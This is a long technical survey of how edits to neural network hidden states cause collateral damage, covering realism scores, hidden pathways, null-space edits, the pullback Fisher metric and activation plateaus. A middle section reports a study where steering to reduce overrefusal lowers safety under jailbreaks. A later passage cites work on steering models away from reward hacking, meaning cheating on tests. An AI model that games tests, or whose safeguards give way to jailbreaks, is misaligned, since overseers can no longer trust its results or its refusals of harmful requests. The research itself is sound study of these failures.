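The main experiment with the concept bottleneck model raised the value of each concept that the image's labels marked as present. On 5,790 bird photographs, a medium-strength edit increased accuracy from 76.5% to 77.2%, but collateral damage was 17.8%, meaning that about 790 of the initially correct predictions became wrong. Accuracy still rose slightly because about 830 wrong predictions became right.

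On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a fourfold increase in edit strength raised error correction from 41% to 53% and collateral damage from 2.7% to 17.3%. The most damaging edit, which replaced all the concept values with ones and zeros taken from the labels, broke 49.8% of the correct predictions. Shi and colleagues attribute this damage to a combination of the loss of the original magnitudes, a large shift away from the values the classifier normally receives, and concepts missing from the labels. Of these, a realism score could detect only the shift.

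They also shuffled which concepts were raised, keeping the number raised per image the same. Accuracy on the bird photographs fell to 53.5%, compared with 83.2% when the same mild edit raised the right concepts. The two edits have the same length before the network rescales the concept values, so length could not have predicted the difference. These edits changed an explicit list of concepts, and damage rates may differ for hidden states in an ordinary classifier.

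Separate test sets can also distinguish the intended effect from damage. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the blond examples but only 0.5% of the others. The classifier therefore learned to rely on the timestamp, and they subtracted the timestamp's direction from the hidden state. They measured the intended effect by accuracy on photographs that all carried a timestamp, and the damage by accuracy on clean photographs.

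With a standard concept direction, accuracy improved slightly on the stamped photographs and dropped significantly on the clean ones. The edit also suppressed other concepts because their directions overlapped with this one. When Erogullari and colleagues trained the directions to be at right angles to each other, the edited classifier did well on both sets.

All of these measures compare the edited output with the original output or with a class label. Comparing the edited output with what a perfect edit would produce would be better, but the perfect edit's output is rarely known. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) created a setting where it is known. One of their models learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. If an edit is supposed to flip one piece, the rules determine which moves should become legal or illegal.

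Each edit gets two scores. The Edit Index covers only the outputs that should change, and runs from −1 if they match the original situation to +1 if they match the edited one. Edit Fidelity covers the whole output, and is 1 for a perfect result and 0 for a result no better than making no edit. In a simulated world of moving discs, one method reached an Edit Index of +0.38 with an Edit Fidelity of only 0.05. It moved the right part of the output towards its target, but the output as a whole was hardly more accurate than without the edit.

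### Specificity in language models

Steering a language model can change behaviours that no fixed list of tokens or classes captures. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé call an edit specific if it changes only the property it targets, and they divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means it keeps behaviours closely related to the target. Robust specificity means it keeps these related behaviours even on unusual or hostile inputs.

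Their case study is overrefusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to reject harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The steering should make the model answer these requests but still refuse harmful ones. They measured general specificity with perplexity and with accuracy on a general knowledge benchmark and a school mathematics benchmark. For control specificity, they had a second model judge how harmful the answers to harmful requests were. For robust specificity, they put jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, in front of the same harmful requests.

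One of the steering methods was designed to preserve genuine refusals. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised the share of harmless requests answered on one test from 0.84 to 0.93. Accuracy on the two benchmarks changed by no more than 0.02. The safety score fell only from 0.97 to 0.94 on harmful requests, but it fell from 0.55 to 0.30 with jailbreaks. All five methods included a step to preserve refusals, yet safety under jailbreaks fell for each of them on all four models.

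The ranking of the methods also depended on which outcome was measured. On a Qwen model, one method cut accuracy on the knowledge benchmark from 0.62 to 0.33 and badly damaged fluency. Yet it had the smallest loss of safety under jailbreaks in the comparison, at 0.05, possibly because a model that no longer writes coherently gives fewer usable harmful answers. A realism score that rated this edit the worst would correctly predict the damage to general ability but wrongly predict a large loss of safety.

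Few researchers had measured more than general specificity. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight tested fluency or general performance, two tested related behaviours, and none tested whether those behaviours held up under hostile inputs.

### What output measures miss

The jailbreak results show that an outcome measure covers only the inputs tested. An edit may look harmless on ordinary text but cause damage on inputs outside the test set.

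An edit's effect can also be delayed. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, rotated parts of the hidden state throughout text generation. Rotating the directions along which prompts differed most changed the next token in 64% of prompts. Rotating a second set of directions, with less variation, typically changed the text only several tokens later. Next-token KL can detect a shift in probabilities before the chosen token changes, but measuring it at a single position leaves out later effects.

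Guda argues more broadly that output metrics capture only a small part of a model's internal change, because most directions in the hidden state have little direct influence on the next token. This argument is more convincing for a single token than for a long text, because Guda also found that disrupting those directions often redirected or destroyed the generated text.

If later layers cancel an edit, or the final matrix maps it to zero, the output doesn't change and every measure in this section gives zero for the inputs tested. That is the right result for someone who cares only about behaviour on those inputs, but it doesn't show whether the network still computes its answer in the normal way.

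### Choosing an outcome for the purpose

Plain KL and the rise in loss suit edits where any change in the output is an error, such as replacing a hidden state with its sparse-autoencoder reconstruction. Off-target KL at equal concept probability is more suitable for steering towards a concept with a clear list of tokens, with plain KL used alongside it to catch cases like edit C.

A doctor who corrects a concept in an X-ray classifier needs to know how often the correction makes a correct diagnosis wrong. Collateral damage measures this, and because each correct diagnosis either stays correct or becomes wrong, AUROC is a natural way to test whether a realism score predicts it. A company releasing a steered chatbot needs to test related behaviours under hostile inputs, because safety can fall sharply while perplexity and benchmark accuracy barely change. For a researcher testing a mechanism,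 no output measure is sufficient, as Grant and colleagues showed with a small network they built.

The choice between plain KL and off-target KL can determine whether a realism score appears to work. If a score rates edit B as less typical than edit A, its ranking matches the order by off-target KL but reverses the order by plain KL.

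## Does an unnatural hidden state imply damage?

The case for realism scores has four steps:

1. Editing a hidden state moves it out of the region that natural states occupy.
2. Training adjusted the later layers only on states from that region.
3. The later layers therefore behave unreliably on states outside it.
4. The further an edit moves the state outside the region, the more damage it does.

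Researchers already choose methods on this basis. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which steers language models away from cheating on tests, prefers small edits because they are less likely to push the hidden state off-manifold and degrade the model's abilities. Each step in this reasoning needs its own evidence, and the last two have clear counterexamples.

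### Almost every edit leaves the natural region

Replacing a few coordinates of a hidden state can move it outside almost any region. Grant and colleagues prove this first for a disc. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius r. One natural state lies on the right-hand edge and another at the top. A patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second produces a state √2 × r from the centre, which is outside the disc.

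The general theorem is that a region contains the result of every such patch only if it contains every combination of the coordinate values that occur in it. Any such combination can be built by patching in one coordinate at a time, so if no patch leaves the region, the combination is inside it. Among convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition, so balls, ellipsoids and tilted boxes do not.

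This guarantees that some patches leave the region, but they may be a minority. If a researcher picks both states uniformly at random from the disc, about 9% of patches end outside it.

For steering, the result is stronger. The proof that a random steering vector almost surely leads to a state no prompt can produce also covers the vectors researchers use in practice, which are differences between average states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* treats the gap between a steered state and a given prompt's natural state as a function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero, so finding one setting of the weights with a nonzero gap proves that the gap is almost surely nonzero. Someone could still design a vector that exactly reproduces another prompt's state at one token position, but the states would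 almost surely differ at the next.

Experiments on three small chat models agreed with the theory. A search algorithm recovered the original prompts from natural states but failed at the first token on every steered prompt. When the researchers made it accept the closest match at each position, it usually returned the original prompt, even at high edit strengths. The model then gave its unsteered answer to that prompt.

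However, an unreachable state is not necessarily improbable. Adding a millionth to one coordinate of a natural state will almost always make it unreachable in exact arithmetic, but its score on any sensible distance measure would be ordinary. Conversely, a prompt of random characters produces a reachable state that may be far from everything in the reference set. The theorems also do not establish how close steered states come to natural ones. If every edit counts as off-manifold, a yes-or-no label cannot rank edits, and its AUROC is 0.5.

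### Training covered more than the reference set

Ordinary training adjusts the later layers only on states that the earlier layers produce. But a reference set of a few thousand states represents a tiny part of the text that a language model processes in training, so an edited state can be far from the reference set and still resemble states the later layers were trained on.

The earlier layers also change during training, so the later layers learn from many states that the finished network no longer produces. A realism score compares an edit with a sample from the finished network, and that sample only approximates the states the later layers learned from. Researchers can also change what those layers have learned. When Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned the later layers of their X-ray classifier, the same concept corrections began to work.

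### Some departures do nothing

A layer can handle a state well without any training on it. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it lies in the behavioural null-space, which is the set of changes that leave the output the same:

v is in the behavioural null-space if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every state x in X

Here ψ is the computation after the edit and X is the set of states under study. One example is a vector that the next layer's matrix maps to zero. For another, suppose the later layers use only the sign of a coordinate b. On natural inputs, b is 1 when another coordinate a is low and 3 when a is high. Patching b = 1 into a state where a is high creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change because b is still positive.

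Such a departure can still mislead someone who studies a layer partway through ψ. A researcher may also edit the null space on purpose, to confirm that the edit has no effect.

Realism scores can flag many harmless edits. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built a small classifier with extra pathways that natural inputs never activate. They compared harmful edits, which relied on these pathways, with harmless null-space edits. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the harmful edits, nearest-neighbour distance also flagged 94.8% of the harmless ones, and Mahalanobis distance flagged 99.6%.

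### A circuit in which equal distances hide different mechanisms

Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural states but affects the output after an edit. Their example, the small network mentioned earlier, can be worked out by hand. The hidden state has four coordinates and feeds three units, each of which outputs 0 if its sum is negative:

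unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds up the three units and predicts class A if the total is above 0. Class A has two natural states, A1 and A2, and class B has two, B1 and B2. The edit subtracts the average class-B state from the average class-A state and adds the difference, [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5], to B1 and B2.

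| State | Coordinates | Units 1, 2, 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| B1 edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 edited | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Either edit, projected | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both edits change the prediction to A, as intended. For the edited B1, that prediction comes entirely from unit 3, which is 0 for all four natural states. The edited B2 produces the same unit values as A1, so anything computed after these units would also be the same as for A1.

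The most common scores are the same for both edits. Both edits have a length of 0.866, and both edited states are 0.866 from the nearest natural state. Mahalanobis distance, computed without h₃ because h₃ never varies, is √3 ≈ 1.73 for both edited states and for each of the four natural states, so it would flag neither edit. Plain distance from the average natural state is larger for the edited B1 (0.83) than for the other edited state (0.43), but the circuit's natural states give a researcher no reason to prefer that score.

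As a check, Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited state onto the convex hull of class A, the set of all weighted averages of that class's natural states. Here the hull is the line segment from A1 to A2, and both edits project to its midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. The total there is 0, so the network no longer predicts A. They take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the natural region.

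But the projection cancels both edits, including the one that never activated unit 3. In the edited B2, unit 1 is positive only because h₄ is 0.5, and h₄ is always 0 in class A, so that edit produces a natural result from an unnatural combination of inputs. The projection test shows that both edits depend on leaving the hull, but it doesn't show which one uses a hidden pathway.

The midpoint is also unnatural, at a distance of 0.707 from the nearest natural state. The network doesn't assign it to class A, even though it is the exact average of that class. Moving a state inside the hull can therefore remove the intended effect and still leave a state that the network would not reach by itself.

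### Damage that appears only in another context

An edit can also cause a dormant change, which has no effect in one context but alters the output in another. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and a number v₄ that stands for the context. The network now predicts the class with the highest of these scores, and the earlier letter wins a tie:

A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

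B = 0.25

C = unit 3 + v₄ − 1

For the edited B1, A and B are both 0.25 and C is v₄ − 0.5. The network predicts A while v₄ is below 0.75 and C above that. For natural states, unit 3 is 0, so the network cannot predict C unless v₄ exceeds 1.25. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit therefore causes an error that no natural state would produce. A researcher who tests the edit only at v₄ = 0 would see the intended answer and miss this error.

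The edited B2 has no such weakness because its unit values match those of A1. Length, nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance are therefore the same for both edits, even though only one of them fails in some contexts. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every context, and recommend testing edits in several.

### Hidden pathways in language models

A hand-built circuit shows that hidden pathways are possible, but not that they are common. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) looked for one in GPT-2 Small. Their sentences mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then say that John gave something to someone, so the model should continue with "Mary". They searched one feed-forward layer for a direction they could patch to make the model favour "John".

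The patch they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction dropped to 13.5%, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. Activations along that part differ strongly between the two sentences, so including it makes the patch move the state a long way along the whole direction. This includes movement along another part that hardly varies on natural inputs but does affect the output. Patching the entire layer, which inserts a natural activation, slightly increased the preference for the right name.

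The same test supported a direction in the residual stream. Patching along it reduced the preference by 140.7%, reversing it, and the reduction was still 127.5% after the part of the direction least connected to the relevant attention heads was removed. Patching along a direction therefore does not always involve hidden pathways.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) question this evidence. The patch in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that partial shifts matter because several components usually contribute to one answer.

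Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a direction that carries the signal. In a three-unit network, a patch along such a direction should raise the output from 1 to 5, but without the null-space part it reaches only 1.8. The output does reach 5 if the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in the code that Makelov and colleagues used. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to strengthen their objection, but here it removes the objection. Because this network has only one output, rescaling also restores the full effect of the misleading direction, so the example doesn't settle whether the test works.

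Nobody knows for certain which edits to a real model work by a natural route. Liu and Chen therefore created cases with a known answer by planting hidden pathways in four language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. Liu and Chen then switched them off to determine exactly which edits depended on them.

Liu and Chen next tested whether realism scores could pick out, among edits that produced the intended answer, those that relied on a planted pathway. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, worse than chance, because the edits that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states. On a second task, matching verbs to singular or plural subjects, their AUROCs never exceeded 0.62. Reversing the scores would help on the first task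 but hurt on parts of the second. Mahalanobis distance was also inconsistent, with an AUROC of 0.32 in one test and 0.82 in another.

A test of the later layers did better. It limits each unit in those layers to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's decision disappears. When the planted pathway pushed individual units out of their natural range, the test's AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00. When every unit stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

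These results do not show how common hidden pathways are in ordinary use, because Liu and Chen added the pathways themselves. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their natural range. In an unmodified Qwen model, the figure was about 30% for one kind of edit on the verb task, but Liu and Chen had designed that edit to avoid the directions that carry the natural signal. These figures could be higher if they also counted edits that relied on unusual combinations of units within their natural range.

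### Larger departures and larger damage

*Why Steering Works* (2026) explicitly assumes the final step of the argument, that the model's output steadily loses validity as stronger steering moves the state further off-manifold. The assumption helps the paper fit curves to steering results, but a good fit along one steering direction would not show that distance from the manifold predicts which of two edits in different directions does more damage.

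Some evidence supports a link between unnatural hidden states and damage. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering in a straight line with steering along a curved surface fitted to natural states, using questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the surface gave outputs closer to those the model produces without an edit, as the argument predicts. However, these tasks involve concepts with an unusually simple structure, like the cycle of weekdays.

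Other results count against a general rule that unnatural hidden states imply damage. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) identified directions in which tiny changes to a steering vector can cause large and erratic changes in behaviour. Across three models, steering along these directions reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested, at rates of 53% to 100%. A long edit in the behavioural null-space does no damage, so a short edit in one of these directions may do more.

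A given distance therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of damage. Distance could still be related to damage on average, depending on which directions researchers tend to edit in. If most methods edit in similar directions, longer edits may well do more damage.

### Risk indicators and the purpose of an edit

A realism score can be useful even though the counterexamples show that an unnatural state doesn't always mean damage. A researcher with a thousand candidate edits and time to test fifty would benefit from any score that tends to rank the damaging ones near the top. Grant and colleagues defend their method for reducing divergence similarly, saying that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways without eliminating them. In one of their synthetic tasks, greater divergence also predicted worse performance in new conditions.

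How useful a realism score is depends on how often each kind of departure occurs. It will raise many false alarms on a method whose edits mostly fall in the null-space, and it will miss many failures on a method that optimises edits until they activate a hidden pathway. Evidence from one method therefore does not automatically apply to another.

Some tools therefore combine a realism score with a measure of the output. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that rate other models' answers, flags a patched component if it lies more than two standard deviations from its natural values. It then labels the departure harmless if the patch has less than a tenth of the effect it is compared against, and pernicious otherwise. This rule loses the main advantage of a realism score, which is that it doesn't require computing the edited output. The rule would also label a patch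 pernicious if it exceeded the distance threshold and had a large effect, even if it worked by a natural route.

Grant and colleagues stress that harm also depends on the claim the edit is meant to support. The edited B1 supports the claim that adding the vector can make the network predict A, but not a claim about how the network normally works. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" even for hidden pathways, because they consider these pathways real facts about how a network represents information.

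When a doctor corrects a concept in an X-ray classifier, it may not matter if the classifier reaches the right diagnosis in an unusual way, but a dormant change does matter. The same kind of correction may work on the test images and fail on the next patient's X-ray.

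## Why edits at the same distance have different effects

The layers after an edit amplify some changes to a hidden state and shrink others, so two edits of the same length can affect the output very differently. For small edits, a short formula gives the resulting KL divergence. Comparing it with the formula for Mahalanobis distance shows when that distance ranks edits correctly.

### The small-edit law

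Suppose an edit adds a vector v to a hidden state and changes each token's logit by some amount Δz. The softmax function then multiplies each token's probability by exp(Δz) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Putting these new probabilities into the definition of KL divergence gives an exact expression:

KL(p ‖ p′) = log(average of exp(Δz)) − average of Δz

Both averages weight each token by its original probability. If the changes are small, the first term is approximately the average of Δz plus half its variance. The averages cancel, which leaves:

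KL ≈ ½ × variance of Δz

In Xu's "cup" and "glass" example, the logits change by +0.5 and −0.5. The variance of these changes is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.12.

The Jacobian J connects this to the edited layer. It is a table of derivatives that gives the change in each logit per unit of change in each coordinate of the hidden state, so Δz ≈ Jv. Substituting this gives the small-edit law:

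KL ≈ ½ vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The matrix F, which gives the variance, is the Fisher information of the output, a measure of how strongly a probability distribution responds to changes in its parameters. Multiplying F by J on both sides "pulls back" this information to the edited layer, so Wang and colleagues call G the pullback Fisher metric. They write G in terms of the final hidden state rather than the logits, but the matrix is the same.

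According to this law, doubling a small edit quadruples the KL, and reversing its direction does not change the KL. Both J and p depend on the text, so every token position in every prompt has its own G.

### When Mahalanobis distance gives the same ranking

The squared Mahalanobis length of an edit v is vᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural states. If the edit starts from the average natural state, this is also the squared Mahalanobis distance of the edited state. Like the small-edit law, it is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of squares and products of the edit's coordinates. The two forms can rank all small edits in the same order only if G is proportional to Σ⁻¹. Otherwise, some small edits with equal Mahalanobis length have different KLs.

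Suppose natural states have variance 100 along one axis and 1 along another. Edit A moves the state 10 units along the first axis, edit B moves it 2 units along the second, and edit C moves it 30 units along the first. The table gives the KL for each edit in three possible networks, assuming the small-edit law holds exactly.

| Edit | Mahalanobis length | KL if G = diag(0.01, 0.01) | KL if G = diag(0.0001, 0.25) | KL if G = diag(0.0025, 0.25) |
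|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| B | 2 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | 0.045 | 1.125 |

The first network is equally sensitive along both axes, so Mahalanobis length puts A and B in the wrong order. The second is much more sensitive along the axis where natural states vary little, and Mahalanobis length puts A and B in the right order. But testing only those two edits would be misleading, because C has a greater Mahalanobis length than B and less than a tenth of B's KL. G is proportional to Σ⁻¹ only in the third network, where the KL is always one eighth of the squared Mahalanobis length.

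How much two edits with the same Mahalanobis length can differ in KL depends on the product of variance and sensitivity along each axis. The products are 1 and 0.01 in the first network, which allows a 100-fold difference, and 0.01 and 0.25 in the second, which allows a 25-fold difference.

G may resemble Σ⁻¹ along some directions but not others. If natural states vary little along a direction that carries information the model uses, the later layers must amplify that variation for it to affect the output, so sensitivity is high where variance is low. But natural states may also vary little along a direction because the model doesn't use it, and then sensitivity is low too. The usual Mahalanobis distance also applies one Σ to every prompt, while G changes from prompt to prompt. G could be proportional to Σ⁻¹ on every prompt only if its scale were all that changed.

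### How uneven the sensitivity is

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small at four layers, using 100 contexts for each. The model's sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. The effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the sensitivity, was 18 out of 768 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. The largest eigenvalue was typically about 50 to 95 million times the smallest. Under the small-edit law, edits of equal length along the two corresponding eigenvectors would differ in KL by the same factor.

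Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, found a similar concentration in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen-2.5. They used the participation ratio, another count of the directions that share the sensitivity:

participation ratio = (sum of the eigenvalues of G)² ÷ (sum of their squares)

The median was between 23 and 47 directions, or about 1% of the dimensions. It was lowest in the early layers. If the ratio is exactly 1% of the dimensions, the most sensitive direction has at least 100 times the small-edit KL of an average random direction.

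Experiments that use only random directions can easily miss this. A random direction in thousands of dimensions has a small component along almost every eigenvector of G, so random directions have similar effects. With a participation ratio of 25, the standard deviation of the KLs of equal-length random edits in one context is only about 28% of their mean.

The directions researchers choose for steering tend to have larger effects than random directions of the same length. Shafran and Geva call the square root of vᵀGv the capacity of an edit, and compared it across directions of equal length. The average difference in activations between texts with and without a concept had 90% more capacity than random directions, and the directions of linear probes had 38% more. Since KL grows with the square of capacity, 90% more capacity means about 3.6 times the KL. This conversion is approximate because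 they summed capacity over nine token positions.

These results seem to count against Mahalanobis distance as a predictor of an edit's effect. The difference between two averages of natural states probably lies along directions in which natural states vary more than along a random direction. It would then have a smaller Mahalanobis length than a random edit of the same ordinary length, but a larger effect on the output. This is an inference, because the experiment grouped directions by how researchers obtained them, not by their Mahalanobis length.

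### Does the law hold for edits of practical size?

Shafran and Geva compared predicted and observed KL for 64 random directions at 14 strengths, from 0.3 to 128. The predictions closely matched the observed values in all four models. Shafran and Geva also checked later token positions, up to 16 after the edit, where the match generally improved, except in Qwen.

This supports the law as a description of how KL grows with edit strength, but it only weakly tests whether G ranks directions correctly. The predicted KL for a single direction grows by a factor of about 180,000 between the lowest and highest strengths, while random directions in one context differ from each other by far less, so strength alone could produce most of the agreement. Random directions also have little capacity, so the approximation may fail much sooner for a steering vector of the same length.

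Wang and colleagues tested the direction more specifically by running their steering method with and without the correction from G and comparing the off-target KL at the same concept probability. Without the correction, off-target KL was typically 1.30 times as large on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 times on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 times on Qwen3-8B. The Llama and Qwen figures cover only early and middle layers. On Qwen, the uncorrected version reached at most 36% of its targets, so the 2.45 figure describes a minority of cases.

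Using G to choose a direction can also work where its estimate of the KL is unreliable. In a small synthetic model, Wang and colleagues calculated the radius within which the law is guaranteed to be accurate and the direction that truly minimised KL. Their steps were typically 82 to 1,183 times longer than that radius, yet the direction they derived from G had a median cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the true best one.

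### Choosing an edit by its distance

A researcher often wants the most natural edit that achieves a given change in a concept. Suppose the concept score rises by qᵀv, where q lists how fast it rises along each axis. Wang and colleagues derive how much more KL an edit v causes than the best edit with the same effect on the score:

KL of v ÷ lowest possible KL = (vᵀGv)(qᵀG⁻¹q) ÷ (qᵀv)²

If the score in the two-axis example depends equally on both axes, so that q = (1, 1), the edit with the smallest Mahalanobis length is proportional to (100, 1), because moving along the first axis adds little Mahalanobis length. This edit causes 1.96 times the lowest possible KL in the first network and 1.23 times in the second. The edit with the smallest ordinary length is proportional to (1, 1). It causes the lowest possible KL in the first network but 625 times the lowest possible in the second. Minimizing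 Mahalanobis length is not optimal in either network, but it avoids the much larger KL that minimizing ordinary length causes in the second.

A distance can also be wrong without doing much harm. If it overestimates the effect of moving in every direction by the same factor, the best edit doesn't change. If it is wrong only along directions that barely affect the output, the extra KL is small. Wang and colleagues conclude that the cosine similarity between an edit and the best edit is a poor guide to how much extra KL the edit causes.

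The right matrix also depends on the layer. No layers follow the final hidden state, so G reduces there to a matrix H that depends only on the output probabilities and the final matrix. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) uses this geometry for a method called dual steering, which moves the average of the final matrix's rows, weighted by token probability, along a concept direction β. For a small edit, this means adding a vector proportional to H⁻¹β to the final hidden state.

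Wang and colleagues tested using H instead of G at earlier layers. At equal concept probability, the off-target KL with H was 1.35 to 2.72 times as large as with G on GPT-2 Small and 1.41 to 3.56 times as large on Qwen. The difference on Llama was not statistically significant. Steering with H also reached only 13 to 37% of the targets on the two larger models, where H hardly changed the direction of the edit at early and middle layers and the method was therefore close to ordinary steering. These results show that a measure of sensitivity taken at the output cannot replace one that accounts for the layers in between.

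### One vector in many contexts

Adding a fixed steering vector moves the hidden state by the same distance in every prompt, yet its effect varies. Shafran and Geva explain this by splitting the effect on a concept's total probability into three factors, again for small edits:

change in concept probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is the square root of vᵀGv, as before. Responsiveness is √(c(1 − c)), where c is the concept's current probability, so it is low if the concept is very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment is the correlation, from −1 to 1, between each token's logit change and whether the token is on the concept's list. Two edits with the same capacity have the same predicted KL, but one may promote the concept and the other suppress it.

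They tested this on 16,000 text passages and 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. The vector raised the concept's probability by 84% less when only capacity was low than when all three factors were high, and by 95% less when only responsiveness was low. When only alignment was low, the vector tended to suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

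The direction that best promotes a concept also changed with context. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts were almost at right angles. A direction taken from another context had less than 10% of the local direction's alignment in those layers, and at most 40% in later layers. A realism score with a fixed reference set cannot account for these differences, so at best it can predict a vector's average effect across contexts.

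### Activation plateaus

The small-edit law describes a smooth curve, but a real network's response can stay almost flat and then rise sharply. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau. In 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel reported plateaus in GPT-2, and Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues studied similar "stable regions" in the residual stream.

The small circuit built by Grant and colleagues also has a plateau. If a researcher gradually adds the edit to state B1, all three units stay at 0 until the edit is two-thirds complete. Unit 3 then switches on and the predicted class changes. Every derivative is zero at B1, so a sensitivity measure based on those derivatives predicts no effect at any edit strength. Any method that uses only the starting state will miss this kind of hidden pathway.

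In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured plateaus while controlling for distance. They rotated a hidden state towards a chosen direction without changing its length, so every rotation by the same angle moved the state the same distance. In the main experiments, they did this at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and recorded how far the hidden state moved at the second-to-last layer. They took the median of this response over 30 short text prompts. The plateau-breaking angle was the smallest rotation at which the response crossed a threshold.

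They first planned to use one threshold for all directions. But when they measured the response by KL divergence, the most responsive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive. Some directions never reached a common threshold and others crossed it almost immediately, so they set a separate threshold for each pair of directions.

The gap was less consistent for individual prompts. Two of the directions came from contrasting prompts about wealth and gender. At every angle, each of these produced a larger response than random directions for at least 63% of the prompts, so the order could be reversed for up to 37%.

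### Pure directions and mixtures

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wanted to know whether the model is more sensitive to particular directions, as some theories of neural networks predict. In these theories, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so active features cause slight interference along other features' directions. To compute reliably, the model would have to suppress this interference but still respond to real features. It should then be less sensitive to a mixture of two feature directions than to either one alone.

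They measured the plateau-breaking angle for two directions and for mixtures of them, and fitted the results with:

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

Here x and y are the amounts of the two directions at the edge of the plateau, each divided by the amount needed to reach the edge when that direction is used alone. If p is 2, the edge is part of a circle and mixtures have no disadvantage. If p is above 2, the edge bulges outwards and a mixture needs a larger rotation.

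| Directions | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Contrasts between prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.42 |
| Most active sparse-autoencoder directions | 2.28 |
| Directions optimised for a large response | 2.21 |
| Differences between randomly paired states | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

Differences between randomly paired states are the most informative control because they have the covariance of natural states but no shared concept. Their mean of 2.05 suggests that covariance alone doesn't explain the higher values. Contrast directions also had means above 2 in five other models and when the team changed the layer, the response measure and the source of the prompts.

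The effect is modest. At p = 2.3, the median for contrast directions, an even mixture needs a rotation whose sine is about 5% larger than at p = 2, compared with a theoretical maximum of 41%. However, these directions may only approximate the model's real features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions and 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

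If p is really above 2, no quadratic form can reproduce the edge of the plateau exactly. This rules out vᵀGv and squared Mahalanobis length, however they are rescaled. But the experiment covered only mixtures with positive amounts of both directions, where a quadratic form with a slight interaction between the directions can also produce a 5% bulge. To explain the results, that interaction would need the same sign for most contrast pairs but not for the controls. Reversing one direction in each pair would test this, because the edge would then dent inwards under a quadratic form but still bulge if p is truly above 2.

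### Basins around natural states

Plateaus suggest that the later layers pull a slightly altered state back towards its natural course. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect around natural and synthetic states in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They drew one type of synthetic state from a Gaussian distribution with the same average and covariance as the natural states. These Gaussian states therefore have the same average squared Mahalanobis distance as natural ones, so that average cannot distinguish the two groups.

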